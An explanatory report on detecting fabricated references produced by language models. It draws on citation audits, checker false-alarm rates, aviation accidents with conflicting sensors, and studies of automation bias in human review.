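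In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. News reports often mention a 12-fold rise in a different measure, the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers. That number rose from about 4 in 2023 to 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025.

The software's precision was 91%, so roughly 360 of the 4,046 flagged references may be real. That is only about 4 wrongly flagged references per million checked. But Practical Neurology notes that the validation did not estimate recall, the share of fabricated references that the audit caught. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that considerable details about the methods were missing.

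The audit probably missed a large share of fabricated references. According to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026), it left out the 23% of references that had no PubMed identifier. A non-existent article has no identifier of its own, so a fabricated reference could enter the audit only if an author or a publisher's software had given it another article's identifier.

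*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026, a different team from Zhao, Tang and Qian) audited 111 million references from three preprint servers and PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers. The team searched for each title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex and matched 95.1% of references. A language model then removed references to non-academic sources and helped repair badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. A final Google Scholar search found some of those.

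The auditors compared the rate of unmatched references with the rate in papers written before language models were in wide use, rather than treating every unmatched reference as fabricated. Suppose a checker fails to find 1.0% of the references in papers from 2021 and 1.4% in papers from 2025. Language models can't have caused the 1.0%, so it measures the checker's failures, such as misread titles and gaps in the databases. If those failures are as common in 2025, the extra 0.4 percentage points are fabricated references.

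This is a good design because the checker's errors cancel out, so nobody has to decide which individual references are fabricated. For the same reason, the audit gives an operator a base rate but can't show whether a particular reference is fabricated. In the invented example, 71% of the unmatched references from 2025 would be real.

The unmatched rate was stable until late 2022 and then rose sharply. By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, a server for social science and law. Badalova and Mayr cite the arXiv figure. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025.

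The subtraction works only if the checker's own error rate stays constant, and that rate could be higher for recent works. Databases have had years to add works cited in 2021, but only months to add the newest works cited in August 2025. That lag would raise the unmatched rate even if nobody fabricated a reference. It doesn't easily explain why the rate is higher in papers whose wording suggests that a language model was used, although authors in fast-moving fields may use these models more and cite newer work. Zhao, Wang and colleagues also report that alternative versions of the analysis gave very similar results.

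In PubMed Central, Topaz and colleagues' count for the end of 2025 amounts to about 0.013% of the references they checked, while the excess that Zhao, Wang and colleagues found for August was about 20 times as high. The missing identifiers probably explain much of the gap. An operator who takes a base rate from a published audit should therefore check which references the audit left out.

Both audits also miss some fabricated references that other authors have copied, because, as Tay found, Google Scholar creates entries for works that it finds only in bibliographies. Zhao, Wang and colleagues accept a title if several papers cite it. They found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no real publication but already appear in other papers' reference lists.

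Publication in a journal does little to remove fabricated references. Zhao, Wang and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references and estimated that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained in the journal versions.

### False alarms when fabrication is rare

Suppose 1 in 1,000 references in a set of published papers is fabricated. A database lookup finds no record for any of the fabricated ones, but it also misses 2% of the real ones. In 100,000 references, it flags all 100 fabricated references and 1,998 of the 99,900 real ones. About 95% of its flags are false alarms, even though it classifies 98% of the references correctly.

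The same lookup would be far more useful where fabrication is common. Zhao, Wang and colleagues estimate that 2.2% of references were fabricated in manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten language models for references and could not confirm 42% of the 69,557 they produced. The table keeps the 2% miss rate and changes only the share of fabricated references:

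| Share fabricated | Where the share comes from | False alarms among flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | The example above | 95% |
| 0.39% | arXiv preprints | 84% |
| 2.2% | Manuscripts that arXiv rejected | 47% |
| 42% | References that models wrote on request | 3% |

A second database helps only if it finds real references that the first one missed. If each lookup missed 2% of real references independently, only 0.04% would be missing from both, and false alarms in the first row would fall to 29% of flags. If half of each lookup's misses had a common cause, such as a badly extracted title, false alarms would make up 91% of flags.

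*The 17% Gap* (İlter, 2026) shows how much false alarms can distort an audit. İlter checked 5,514 references from 50 survey papers on AI against Crossref and Semantic Scholar and called the 939 (17.0%) that the search could not trace "phantoms". But İlter attributed 737 of the phantoms (78.5%) to errors in extracting text from PDF files. Another 154 had a DOI that did not resolve, and the extraction software had probably cut some of these DOIs short. Only 48, less than 1% of all the references, resembled no record.

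İlter's finding that the phantom rate barely changed between September 2024 and January 2026 should also have raised doubts. The other two audits found steep rises over much of that period, and a faulty checker would produce a constant rate. İlter instead took the result to mean that AI-assisted carelessness had reached an equilibrium. Running the same software on survey papers from before 2022 would have tested whether the checker was at fault.

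İlter argued that 17% was probably too low, because the audit could not classify another 1,780 references. İlter assumed that 30% of these were also phantoms and estimated a rate of 26.7%. But that figure still includes the 737 references that the audit could not trace because of extraction errors.

Naser's audit had fewer false alarms, as expected for references that came straight from language models. A model with web search rechecked 75 references that the audit had classed as hallucinated and found that 8 were real. With a sample that small, the true share of false alarms could be between about 5% and 20%. The rechecking model could also have accepted as real a fake reference that had been copied elsewhere.

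The audit scored each match out of 100 based on title, authors and year. The headline hallucination rates appear to include every reference scoring below 80, although the recheck found that 71 of 75 references scoring between 65 and 79 were also real. Both errors make the rates too high, though Naser calls them conservative.

Commercial tools raise many false alarms too. Shi and colleagues tested several of them on two sets of references for their CiteAudit benchmark. In the generated set, the real references were clean entries from bibliographic databases and the fakes were altered copies. The real-world set came from actual manuscripts. The last row is the system that Shi and colleagues built themselves:

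| Checker | Real references flagged, generated set | Real references flagged, real-world set | Fakes missed, real-world set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 48% | 22% |
| GPTZero | 17% | 47% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 26% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14% | 14% | 25% |
| CiteAudit system | 4% | 5% | 5% |

GPT-5.2 flagged none of the 3,586 clean references but 1,379 of the 2,889 noisier, less uniform ones from manuscripts. An operator who had tested it only on clean entries would have expected no false alarms. Shi and colleagues call the results on the two sets consistent, but their statistical test covers only how often GPTZero caught fakes, which was 72% in both. Even with their own system, about 98% of flags would be wrong if only 1 reference in 1,000 were fake.

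These models are no longer the newest, and later ones may do better. Commercial models also did not reliably search when Shi and colleagues instructed them to, so a model's answer that an article doesn't exist may be based only on its training data. An operator should run the registry query in ordinary code and save the response.

### When the record itself is wrong

A mismatch between a reference and a record can also be a false alarm, because the software may have fetched the record of another work or the record may contain the mistake.

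Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Our Foundations*, measured both problems in computing education papers published since 2021. They used records from the digital library of ACM, a computing society that publishes many of the field's conferences. Their software linked 39,620 references to ACM publications and flagged 1,278 because the authors did not agree. In 450 of these, the software had linked the reference to the wrong work. The researchers sorted the other 828 by hand:

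| Cause of the mismatch | References |
|---|---|
| ACM's stored copy of the reference was wrong, but the paper itself was right | 229 |
| The paper left out, added, reordered or possibly invented authors | 225 |
| The paper used an acceptable variant | 188 |
| The reference was to a working group report or similar, which people cite in many ways | 150 |
| The paper had a typing error or an unusual form of "et al." | 36 |

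The stored copy was wrong slightly more often than the paper's list of authors. Special characters caused some of the errors in the stored copy, such as the surname Chesñevar being split into "Ches nevar".

Denny and colleagues then looked for fabricated references among the 225 with author errors and another 239 whose titles Semantic Scholar could not match. After repeated manual searches, they classed 30 of the 464 as hallucinated. More may be fabricated, because they classed a reference as hallucinated only if they could prove that some detail was false. At one conference, the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the number of hallucinated references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

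Seventeen of the 30 had a real work's title but at least some invented authors. A check that looks only for the title would pass all 17, so the audits by Topaz and by Zhao, Wang and colleagues would probably miss references like these. For such references, the registry's list of authors is the most useful signal, and the system can often correct the reference instead of withholding it. It should first confirm it has the right record, for instance by checking that the DOI, title and year all agree.

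Medication lists in electronic health records are also hard to keep accurate because patients' medicines change. A list can be incomplete because it omits a painkiller the patient buys without a prescription, or wrong because it still shows a blood thinner the patient stopped taking months ago. A pharmacist can find both errors by interviewing the patient and looking at the medicine containers, but a system that always ranks the record above the patient's account would repeat them.

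An entry on such a list becomes less reliable with time. If patients stop taking 2% of their listed drugs each month and nobody updates the list, about 6% of the entries are wrong after three months and about 22% after a year. These numbers are invented, but because entries go out of date, an operator needs to know when the list was last reviewed as well as its average accuracy. A bibliographic record rarely goes out of date this way, since an article's authors and year seldom change after publication.

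### When silence counts as evidence

Whether an empty search is evidence against a reference depends on the database's coverage, the matching rule and the time since publication.

Database coverage varies with the kind of work, so average coverage over all references can mislead. Many legitimate references in İlter's survey papers pointed to code repositories, technical reports and blogs, which the databases don't index. A checker should identify such works first and report that it could not check them.

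The matching rule can miss a work that is in the database. An operator can measure coverage and matching errors together by running the whole checker on references known to be real. Reference lists from before 2022 are a convenient source, because language models wrote almost none of them. The lists should come from the same kinds of papers and pass through the same text extraction as the references the system will check.

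When fabrication is rare, a small sample is not enough to test a checker. If 1 reference in 1,000 is fabricated, about half of all flags are false alarms even if the checker misses only 0.1% of real references. To show with 95% confidence that it misses no more than that, an operator would need to test it on about 3,000 real references without a single miss.

An audit that uses only old references can't measure how long databases take to add new works. An article published last week may have no record yet, so the operator also needs a sample of recent articles taken from journals' own websites.

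All ten models in Naser's audit hallucinated references more often when the prompt asked for recent works than when it asked for foundational ones. The overall rates were 74.1% and 55.0%, respectively. Both are hard to reconcile with the audit's overall rate of 42%, so the direction of the difference is more trustworthy than its size. Part of the difference may also come from real recent works that were counted as hallucinated because the databases had not yet added them. A recent reference is therefore more likely to be fabricated, but failing to find it in a database is weaker evidence of fabrication than it would be for an older reference.

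Agreement among models doesn't overcome these limits. When at least three of Naser's models cited the same work, the databases confirmed it 95.6% of the time. But models probably cite well-known works more often, and databases probably cover them better, so this result is little help in judging a reference that the databases lack.

A complete list of what a journal or conference published can show that a reference is wrong, whereas a missing database record may only mean that the database is incomplete. One reference that Denny and colleagues examined gave the pages 974–980 in a volume of conference proceedings. No paper in that volume starts on page 974, so the reference had to be wrong.

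In the running example, the system could look up other articles from the same journal and year in Crossref. If many of them are missing, the empty search is only weak evidence that the article was fabricated. If Crossref has at least 99% of them, the article is more likely to be fabricated than real, and the system should withhold the reference.

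## Accident reports: aircraft systems with conflicting instruments or instructions

Airliners carry duplicate sensors, and their crews also receive instructions from air traffic controllers, so aircraft designers have dealt with conflicting sources for decades. When a conflict ends in a crash, investigators can use the flight recorders to determine, often to the second, what information each source gave and what the crew and the software did. At Überlingen in 2002, two crews followed different sources. On XL Airways Germany flight 888T in 2008, two of three sensors failed in the same way. In the Boeing 737 MAX, software acted on one sensor's readings without comparing them with another's.

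### Überlingen: two crews with different priorities

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo plane with two pilots were flying on crossing courses at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. Both aircraft had TCAS, a device that detects nearby aircraft. It first gives a traffic warning and then, if the danger persists, an instruction to climb or descend. The devices on the two aircraft coordinate, so one crew hears "climb" and the other hears "descend".

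One controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft while his colleague rested. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau, gives this sequence:

| Time | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Traffic warning | Traffic warning |
| 21:34:49 | Controller starts telling the crew to descend | |
| 21:34:56 | Crew begins to descend; device says "climb" | Device says "descend"; crew obeys about two seconds later |
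| 21:34:59 | Copilot points out the device's instruction; captain answers that the controller is guiding them down | |
| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats his instruction; crew acknowledges it | |
| 21:35:10 | | Device says "increase descent" |
| 21:35:19 | | Crew reports its descent to the controller |
| 21:35:24 | Device says "increase climb" | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

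All 71 people died. Today the device's instruction prevails over the controller's. According to Code7700, a website for pilots, American crews had always followed the device, and ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, now agrees. BFU found that in 2002 the regulations of ICAO and national authorities, and the procedures of the manufacturer and airlines, were incomplete and partly contradictory. The ambiguity in ICAO's rules had led regulators and manufacturers to interpret them differently, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

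The danger was known before the collision. Law (2002), in *ACAS Bulletin 1*, described an earlier case in which a controller's instruction was the opposite of the device's, and advised all crews to follow the device. Law managed the collision-avoidance programme at EUROCONTROL, a European air traffic organisation, and was still preparing the bulletin when the aircraft collided.

The aircraft at Überlingen collided because one crew followed the device and the other followed the controller. Ranking the device first would have prevented the collision, but so would ranking the controller first. The controller had not told the Boeing's crew to change altitude, so they would have stayed at 36,000 feet and the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below them. There are still good reasons to rank the device first. It measures the other aircraft's position directly and coordinates with that aircraft's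 device, whereas the controller acted late and told the Tupolev's crew that the traffic was to their right when the Boeing was on their left.

Pham Van and Tran's proof does not address this argument for fixed rankings, because their score covers one system choosing one answer. Suppose one component of a writing assistant follows Crossref and deletes the doubtful reference from the bibliography, while another follows the web page and keeps the citation in the text. The reader then finds a citation with no entry in the bibliography. Either ranking would have kept the document consistent if both components had used it. When several components or people act on the same conflict, they therefore need one written priority rule that all of them know. If one component decides and the others only carry out its decision, the need for coordination is no reason to prefer a fixed ranking to weighing the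 evidence.

People may not follow a rule even when it is clear. Squawk7777 (2013), a member of a pilots' forum, quotes a summary of a Swiss report on two aircraft that came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of each other in 2011. One crew first followed the device, then the controller.

### Flight 888T: two sensors frozen at similar angles

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed into the sea near Perpignan, France, during a check flight before XL Airways Germany returned it to its owner. All seven people on board died. The aircraft had three angle-of-attack sensors, small external vanes that measure the angle at which it meets the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wings stall, losing much of their lift. The A320's software normally prevents a stall by limiting the angle, a function Airbus calls a protection.

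Three days earlier, workers had rinsed dust off the aircraft without covering the sensors. Albright (2016), who quotes the official French report, explains that water got into sensors 1 and 2 and froze at cruising altitude. Their vanes stuck within about two minutes of each other, at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees. Both readings were normal for level flight, and the monitoring software gave no warning. Sensor 3 was still working when the aircraft stalled.

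BFU (2015) reports on an A321, a longer version of the A320, that also had two frozen sensors, and describes how such software compares sensor readings. The flight computers average the three readings and reject any sensor whose reading is too far from the average. As long as sensors 1 and 2 both pass, the computers use only those two in their calculations.

Suppose sensors 1 and 2 are stuck at 4 degrees and sensor 3 correctly reads 16. The average is 8, so the working sensor is 8 degrees away from it and the stuck ones are 4 degrees away. In general, if two readings agree and the third differs from them by d, the third is 2d/3 from the average and the others are d/3. As the gap grows, the third sensor reaches the rejection limit first, whether it is right or wrong. If the A320 on flight 888T used the same rule, it could have rejected only the sensor that was working.

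David and Sartorius (2011), investigators at BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, confirm in *Hands across the sea* that the two matching frozen values disabled the protections. The crew, unaware of this, tested the protections by slowing the aircraft and waiting for them to activate. The software calculated the displayed activation speeds from the frozen sensors, so they fell as the aircraft slowed. The crew kept waiting until the stall warning sounded at 99 knots. They then lost control, and the recording ended 62 seconds after the warning began.

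The A321 incident in 2014 shows the opposite effect. The frozen sensors indicated 4.5 degrees. The protection activates at a lower angle as the aircraft flies faster, and this threshold had dropped to 4.2 degrees when the crew disengaged the autopilot, so the software pushed the nose down. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew levelled off. A fault message listed sensor 3, which was the only one working. Technicians on the ground suggested switching off that sensor's computer if necessary, and the crew did, but it had no effect. About 55 minutes after the descent began, on further advice, they switched off the computer for sensor 2 instead. This disabled the protection, and they landed safely.

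A reference checker that compared scores in this way could make the same mistake. Suppose it scored the running example at 90 for the model's confidence, 95 for the web page and 5 for the empty Crossref search. The average is 63. Crossref is 58 points from the average and the other two are 27 and 32 points from it, so a limit of 40 would remove Crossref from the decision. If the model and the web page had both copied the same error, the checker would have discarded the only signal against the reference.

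### Independence and plausibility limits

Two sources are independent if a fault in one does not make a fault in the other more likely. The frozen sensors were on opposite sides of the fuselage but were not independent, because one careless rinse had affected both. Engineers already knew that one cause could make two sensors wrong at once. Bureau Veritas' *Angle of attack sensors simultaneous positioning at high angle* (1991) required A320 operators to disconnect two wires, because a test command could move two vanes to high angles together and make the aircraft pitch down. Disconnecting the wires removed that common cause but did not protect the sensors from water.

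Flight 888T also had a check that was closer to independent. The aircraft's computers estimated its weight once from the angle of attack and once from the take-off weight minus the fuel burned. The second estimate did not use the vanes, so the ice could not distort both. The estimates diverged, and a cockpit screen showed the message "CHECK GW", for gross weight, but the crew did not notice it.

For a doubtful reference, a comparable check would use a fact that came from neither the model nor the web page. A system could check whether the journal was publishing in the stated year, or whether the neighboring articles' page ranges leave room for the stated page numbers. It should also record where each signal came from, so it can detect when two signals depend on the same text.

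A system with a plausibility limit treats a source as faulty when its reading, or the way the reading changes, goes outside a set bound, even if no other source contradicts it. On flight 888T, the vanes had been stuck for about 40 minutes when the stall warning sounded. A limit on how long a reading may stay constant while the aircraft climbs, descends and changes speed might have exposed both vanes. The limit would need careful testing, because a working sensor's reading also changes little in smooth, level flight.

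An AI system needs similar limits on its own signals. A long run of empty registry searches, for example, is suspicious. With the rates in the running example, about 26% of searches should return nothing:

0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 0.97 = 0.258

If the searches were independent, ten empty results in a row would occur about once in 770,000 attempts. A broken connection or a badly formed query is a much more likely explanation. The system should then search for an article known to be in Crossref, and ignore the empty results if that search fails too.

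### The Boeing 737 MAX: one sensor and no comparison

Lion Air flight 610 crashed near Jakarta on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019. According to Albright (2019), 189 people died in the first accident and 157 in the second. The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which would have made it unstable in some rare situations. Boeing therefore added MCAS, software that lowers the nose when the angle of attack is too high. It does this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface on the tail.

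The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them. *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), by the Indonesian investigators KNKT, found that the Lion Air aircraft was fitted with a faulty sensor before its previous flight. That flight had similar problems, but the crew reported them incompletely and nobody fixed the fault. On the next flight, the false reading led MCAS to force the nose down. According to BAAA, an aircraft accident archive, one sensor that read too high could make the software do this repeatedly. The Ethiopian flight's emergency also began when an angle-of-attack sensor failed, just after take-off.

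Comparing the 737 MAX's two angle-of-attack sensors could not have shown which one was wrong, just as a conflict between a model's answer and the retrieved documents doesn't show which is wrong. But detecting the disagreement would have been enough for MCAS, because the software could have stayed inactive.

The aircraft was supposed to alert the crew when its two sensors disagreed, but the alert was not working. Boeing called the alert inessential for flying the plane, but investigators found that without it the crew could not document the miscalibrated sensor, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. A working alert could therefore have helped mechanics before the next flight, even if it came too late to help the crew in the air. Boeing had also not told pilots about MCAS, which made the system's effects harder to recognise.

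The US Federal Aviation Administration approved a redesign in November 2020. The new software compares both sensors and keeps MCAS off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. MCAS can act only once each time the angle becomes too high, and pilots can always counter its effect by pulling back on the control column. Boeing also had to make the disagreement alert work on every aircraft.

### Safe defaults and limited authority

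A safe default is the action a system takes when it can't tell which source is right, chosen because it would do the least harm if the system were wrong. The redesigned MCAS stays off when its sensors disagree. The A321 in the 2014 incident had a similar default. After its computers rejected sensor 3 and the crew switched off the computer for sensor 2, the software disabled the protection rather than rely on the one remaining source.

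For a reference checker, the safe default is usually to leave the reference out or mark it as unconfirmed. An AI system that manages medication lists is harder to design. If a patient says she has stopped a blood thinner but the record still lists it, either deleting the entry or leaving it unchanged can cause harm. A better default is to keep the entry, mark it as disputed and prevent other software from relying on it until someone has asked the patient.

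A default that hands control to a person is safe only if the person can take over. In 2009, ice probably blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447, and their readings became inconsistent. The Flight Safety Foundation explains that the flight control system worked as designed when it rejected the readings and disengaged the autopilot. The startled crew then pitched the nose up steeply and did not carry out the checklist for unreliable airspeed, and the aircraft stalled. On flight 888T, the software stopped adjusting the stabiliser ten seconds after the stall warning and displayed a message telling the pilots to do it by hand. Nobody reacted, and the stabiliser stayed at its full nose-up position. An AI system that escalates a case should therefore state what it has already done and what it has stopped doing.

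A function has limited authority if a person or another system can easily undo whatever it does in response to a doubtful signal. The original MCAS lacked an adequate limit because it could act again for as long as the false reading continued, so a limit on each action did not limit the total. Similarly, if a system reduces a source's weight by 20% after every conflict, the source keeps only about 11% of its weight after ten conflicts, even if one fault caused them all.

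In the running example, an empty Crossref search could justify holding the reference back or adding a note beside it. It should not allow the system to rewrite the surrounding paragraph or report the author for misconduct. If the system deletes the reference and the author restores it, the system should not act on it again without new evidence.

### Alerts that leave enough time

An alert is useful only if it reaches the person who can act on it, identifies the problem correctly and arrives early enough. The "CHECK GW" message gave the crew of flight 888T little reason to suspect the vanes, and the A321's message identified the wrong sensor. In another incident, reported by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), blocked drain holes caused false readings in all three of an aircraft's airspeed systems. The software detected the disagreement, but engine messages initially pushed the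 alert off the screen. The aircraft landed safely.

The crews also had very different amounts of time. At Überlingen, the planes collided 36 seconds after the opposite instructions were given, while the A321's crew had nearly an hour to exchange text messages with technicians. An instruction to "investigate the disagreement" would have been reasonable for the A321's crew but useless at Überlingen, where the crews needed a rule they had learned in advance.

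An alert about a doubtful reference should state that the model and a web page support it, that a Crossref search found nothing, and whether Crossref normally covers the journal. A label such as "low reliability" omits these details. Timing matters even more when an AI agent acts on its own answers. If the agent submits a manuscript two seconds after sending an alert, the reviewer has no time to stop it. The agent must wait for the reviewer's answer or take a safe default. The next section covers how well reviewers respond to such alerts.

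### How far the comparison holds

Three angle-of-attack sensors measure the same quantity in the same units, so a computer can compare their readings directly. The scores of 90, 95 and 5 in the running example cannot be compared this way because they measure different things. Model confidence is about the model's own answer, the web page shows that somebody listed the article, and the registry search depends on what publishers deposited. A system should therefore convert the signals to likelihood ratios before comparing them.

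Missing data also means different things in aircraft sensors and registry searches. A vane that stops sending a signal normally provides no information about the angle of attack, but an empty registry search can be strong evidence that an article does not exist. Treating the empty search as a failed sensor would discard that evidence, so the system must first establish whether the search failed or ran correctly and found nothing.

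Manufacturers can test sensors under controlled conditions and record their failures over many flights, which is one reason engineers can set limits in advance. A model's error rate can change with the prompt, the subject or the next version of the model. Even in aviation, the rate of joint failures can be hard to determine. After the A321 incident, BFU collected analyses of how often individual sensors had become stuck, but the analyses used different methods, which BFU did not fully know. It left the probability of a similar incident for later investigation.

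Withholding a reference is much safer than withdrawing an aircraft's automation, because a reference checker can usually pause to resolve a conflict and an aircraft in flight cannot. This advantage disappears in an emergency. Suppose a parent asks whether a child has swallowed a dangerous dose of a medicine, and the model, a website and the medicines register give different limits. If the system says nothing, the parent may lose time that matters. A safer default would be to direct the parent to emergency services or a poison centre at once, and to give any advice on which all three sources agree. If withholding a right answer does as much harm as giving a wrong one, the threshold for answering in the earlier calculation falls from a 95.2% probability of being right to 50%.

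Accident reports can show that a mechanism occurs, but not how often, because investigators rarely study the flights on which a fault did no harm. Flight 888T and the A321 show that two of three sensors can freeze at similar values and control the software's decisions. Law describes five events in which poor responses to the collision-avoidance device reduced safety and two in which good responses improved it. He chose these events as illustrations, so their ratio can't be used to estimate how often crews respond well.

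A single accident cannot show how much each cause contributed. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) notes that the official report listed nine contributing factors. On flight 888T, the crew tested the protections at about 3,000 feet, although the Airbus manual specified 14,000. With the extra height to recover, they might have survived the same sensor failure. Investigators can also disagree about the same accident. Fear of Landing's *The BEA Weighs In* describes the French bureau's complaint that the Ethiopian report on flight 302 paid too little attention to what the crew did before MCAS first activated.

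An operator can turn each mechanism into a test. To imitate flight 888T, the operator could give a reference checker a fabricated article, a confident model answer, two web pages copied from the same source, and an empty result from a registry that would list the article if it were real. To imitate a broken sensor, the operator could disconnect the registry and see whether the checker reports real articles as missing. These tests would show whether the system is vulnerable. Measuring how often the same conditions arise in use would require a labelled sample of ordinary cases.

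## Studies of human review of disputed cases

In the running example, the system escalates the doubtful reference because the calculation assumed that the reviewer is always right. Suppose the reviewer instead passes 10% of fabricated references. The reference has a 17.5% chance of being fabricated, and accepting a fabricated reference carries a loss of 20, so the reviewer's misses add 0.175 × 0.10 × 20, or 0.35, to the loss of 0.5 for the review itself. This raises the expected loss from escalation to 0.85. The expected loss from withholding the reference is still 0.82, so the system should withhold it without review.

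More generally, if the reviewer passes a share m of fabricated references and never rejects a real one, the expected cost of review is

0.5 + 20 × m × (1 − p)

where p is the probability that the reference is real. The range in which review is the best action shrinks as m rises:

| Fabricated references the reviewer passes | Review is best when p is between |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% and 97.5% |
| 5% | 75% and 97.4% |
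| 10% | 83.3% and 97.2% |
| 20% | 90% and 96.9% |
| 47.5% or more | never |

Reviewing the doubtful reference is worthwhile only if the reviewer misses less than 9.3% of fabricated references. If the reviewer also rejects 10% of real ones, the limit falls to 6.9%.

These limits apply to the reviewer's accuracy on escalated cases. That accuracy may be lower than the reviewer's average, because the system has already handled the easy cases and a web page that led the retrieval check to a wrong result may also mislead the reviewer.

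### Doctors who see a wrong answer

Most of the evidence on reviewers comes from medicine, where researchers study automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an answer from CORA, a language model that searches medical documents, and the sources it cited. They judged whether each source supported CORA's answer, then gave a final answer. Over 736 decisions, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

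The table covers the decisions in which either the physician or CORA was right at first, but not both:

| First answers | What the physician then did | A source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right | Switched to the right answer | 76.9% of 121 | 34.0% of 50 |
| Physician right, CORA wrong | Kept the right answer | 34.8% of 23 | 92.0% of 25 |

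Physicians followed CORA far more often when a source seemed to support it, whether or not CORA was right. The table doesn't prove that the sources changed the physicians' minds, because the physicians judged the support themselves. Someone who already finds an answer convincing may be quicker to see support for it in the sources, and the wrong answers with apparent support may have come from harder questions. The bottom row also covers only 48 decisions.

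The running example has the same danger, because a web page lists the doubtful article. If a reviewer gave in to such a page as often as these physicians did, in 15 of 23 cases, review would have an expected loss of 2.8, more than three times that of withholding.

A fixed ranking that put CORA first would have done better than the physicians' arbitration. In 219 decisions, exactly one of the two first answers was right. CORA gave the right one in 171 of these (78%), while the physicians ended with the right answer in 141 (64%). Across all 736 decisions, the published figures imply that CORA was right 87.5% of the time, about five percentage points more than the physicians with its help. However, the questions came from existing benchmarks, which a model may have seen in training, and they leave out whatever a doctor could learn by examining the patient.

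The total harm from automation bias also depends on how often the machine is wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which the prediction shown to pathologists was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Adopting a wrong prediction did harm in 12 observations, or 0.2% of the total. By comparison, the physicians who used CORA abandoned a correct answer after wrong advice in 17 of 736 decisions, or 2.3%.

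The rates of harm per wrong answer are much closer, at 10% in the pathology study and 18% in the CORA study. Total harm was lower in pathology mostly because the model was wrong far less often. Reviewers of disputed cases lack that protection, because escalation selects the cases in which the machine is most likely to be wrong.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment with larger effects. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Among inexperienced readers, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was correct to 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The experiment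 measured responses to simulated advice, so the figures may not apply to a product that radiologists use every day.

### When a person adds nothing to the model

In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to help when the people alone were better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, before current language models.

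Later trials with language models have not reversed the pattern. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark for clinical second opinions, Goh and colleagues found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who used AI did better than doctors with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Neither arrangement was clearly better than the AI alone.

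Low confidence in the AI's answer is not enough reason to escalate a case, because the case may be just as hard for the reviewer. Escalation improves accuracy only if the reviewer is more likely than the system to be right about the escalated cases.

A 2023 experiment by Agarwal and colleagues suggests why doctors gain so little from AI advice. Radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their assessments, but on average the predictions did not. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own judgement. They also treated its prediction as independent of their own assessment, although both were based on the same X-ray.

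That second error is the same as counting a copied web page twice. A reviewer could make it by treating the model's high confidence as confirmation of a web page the model had already read. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless training or design could correct these errors, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI help.

### Drug alerts and breast screening

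Reviewers may handle a system's warnings for years, whereas experiments last hours. Hospital prescribing software, for example, warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts.

The figures are old, and a high override rate does not in itself show poor judgement. If 95% of alerts concern harmless prescriptions, a doctor who overrides 95% of alerts may be right every time. But a doctor who has stopped reading the alerts could have the same rate while dismissing 95% of the dangerous ones. An operator therefore has to check a sample of overrides to see whether they were correct. This is especially important for a reference checker used on published papers, where most flags can be false alarms.

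In many European breast screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram separately, and a third reader or a meeting settles any disagreements. The first two readings are independent in that neither radiologist has to start from the other's conclusion, but a faint tumour may be hard for both to see.

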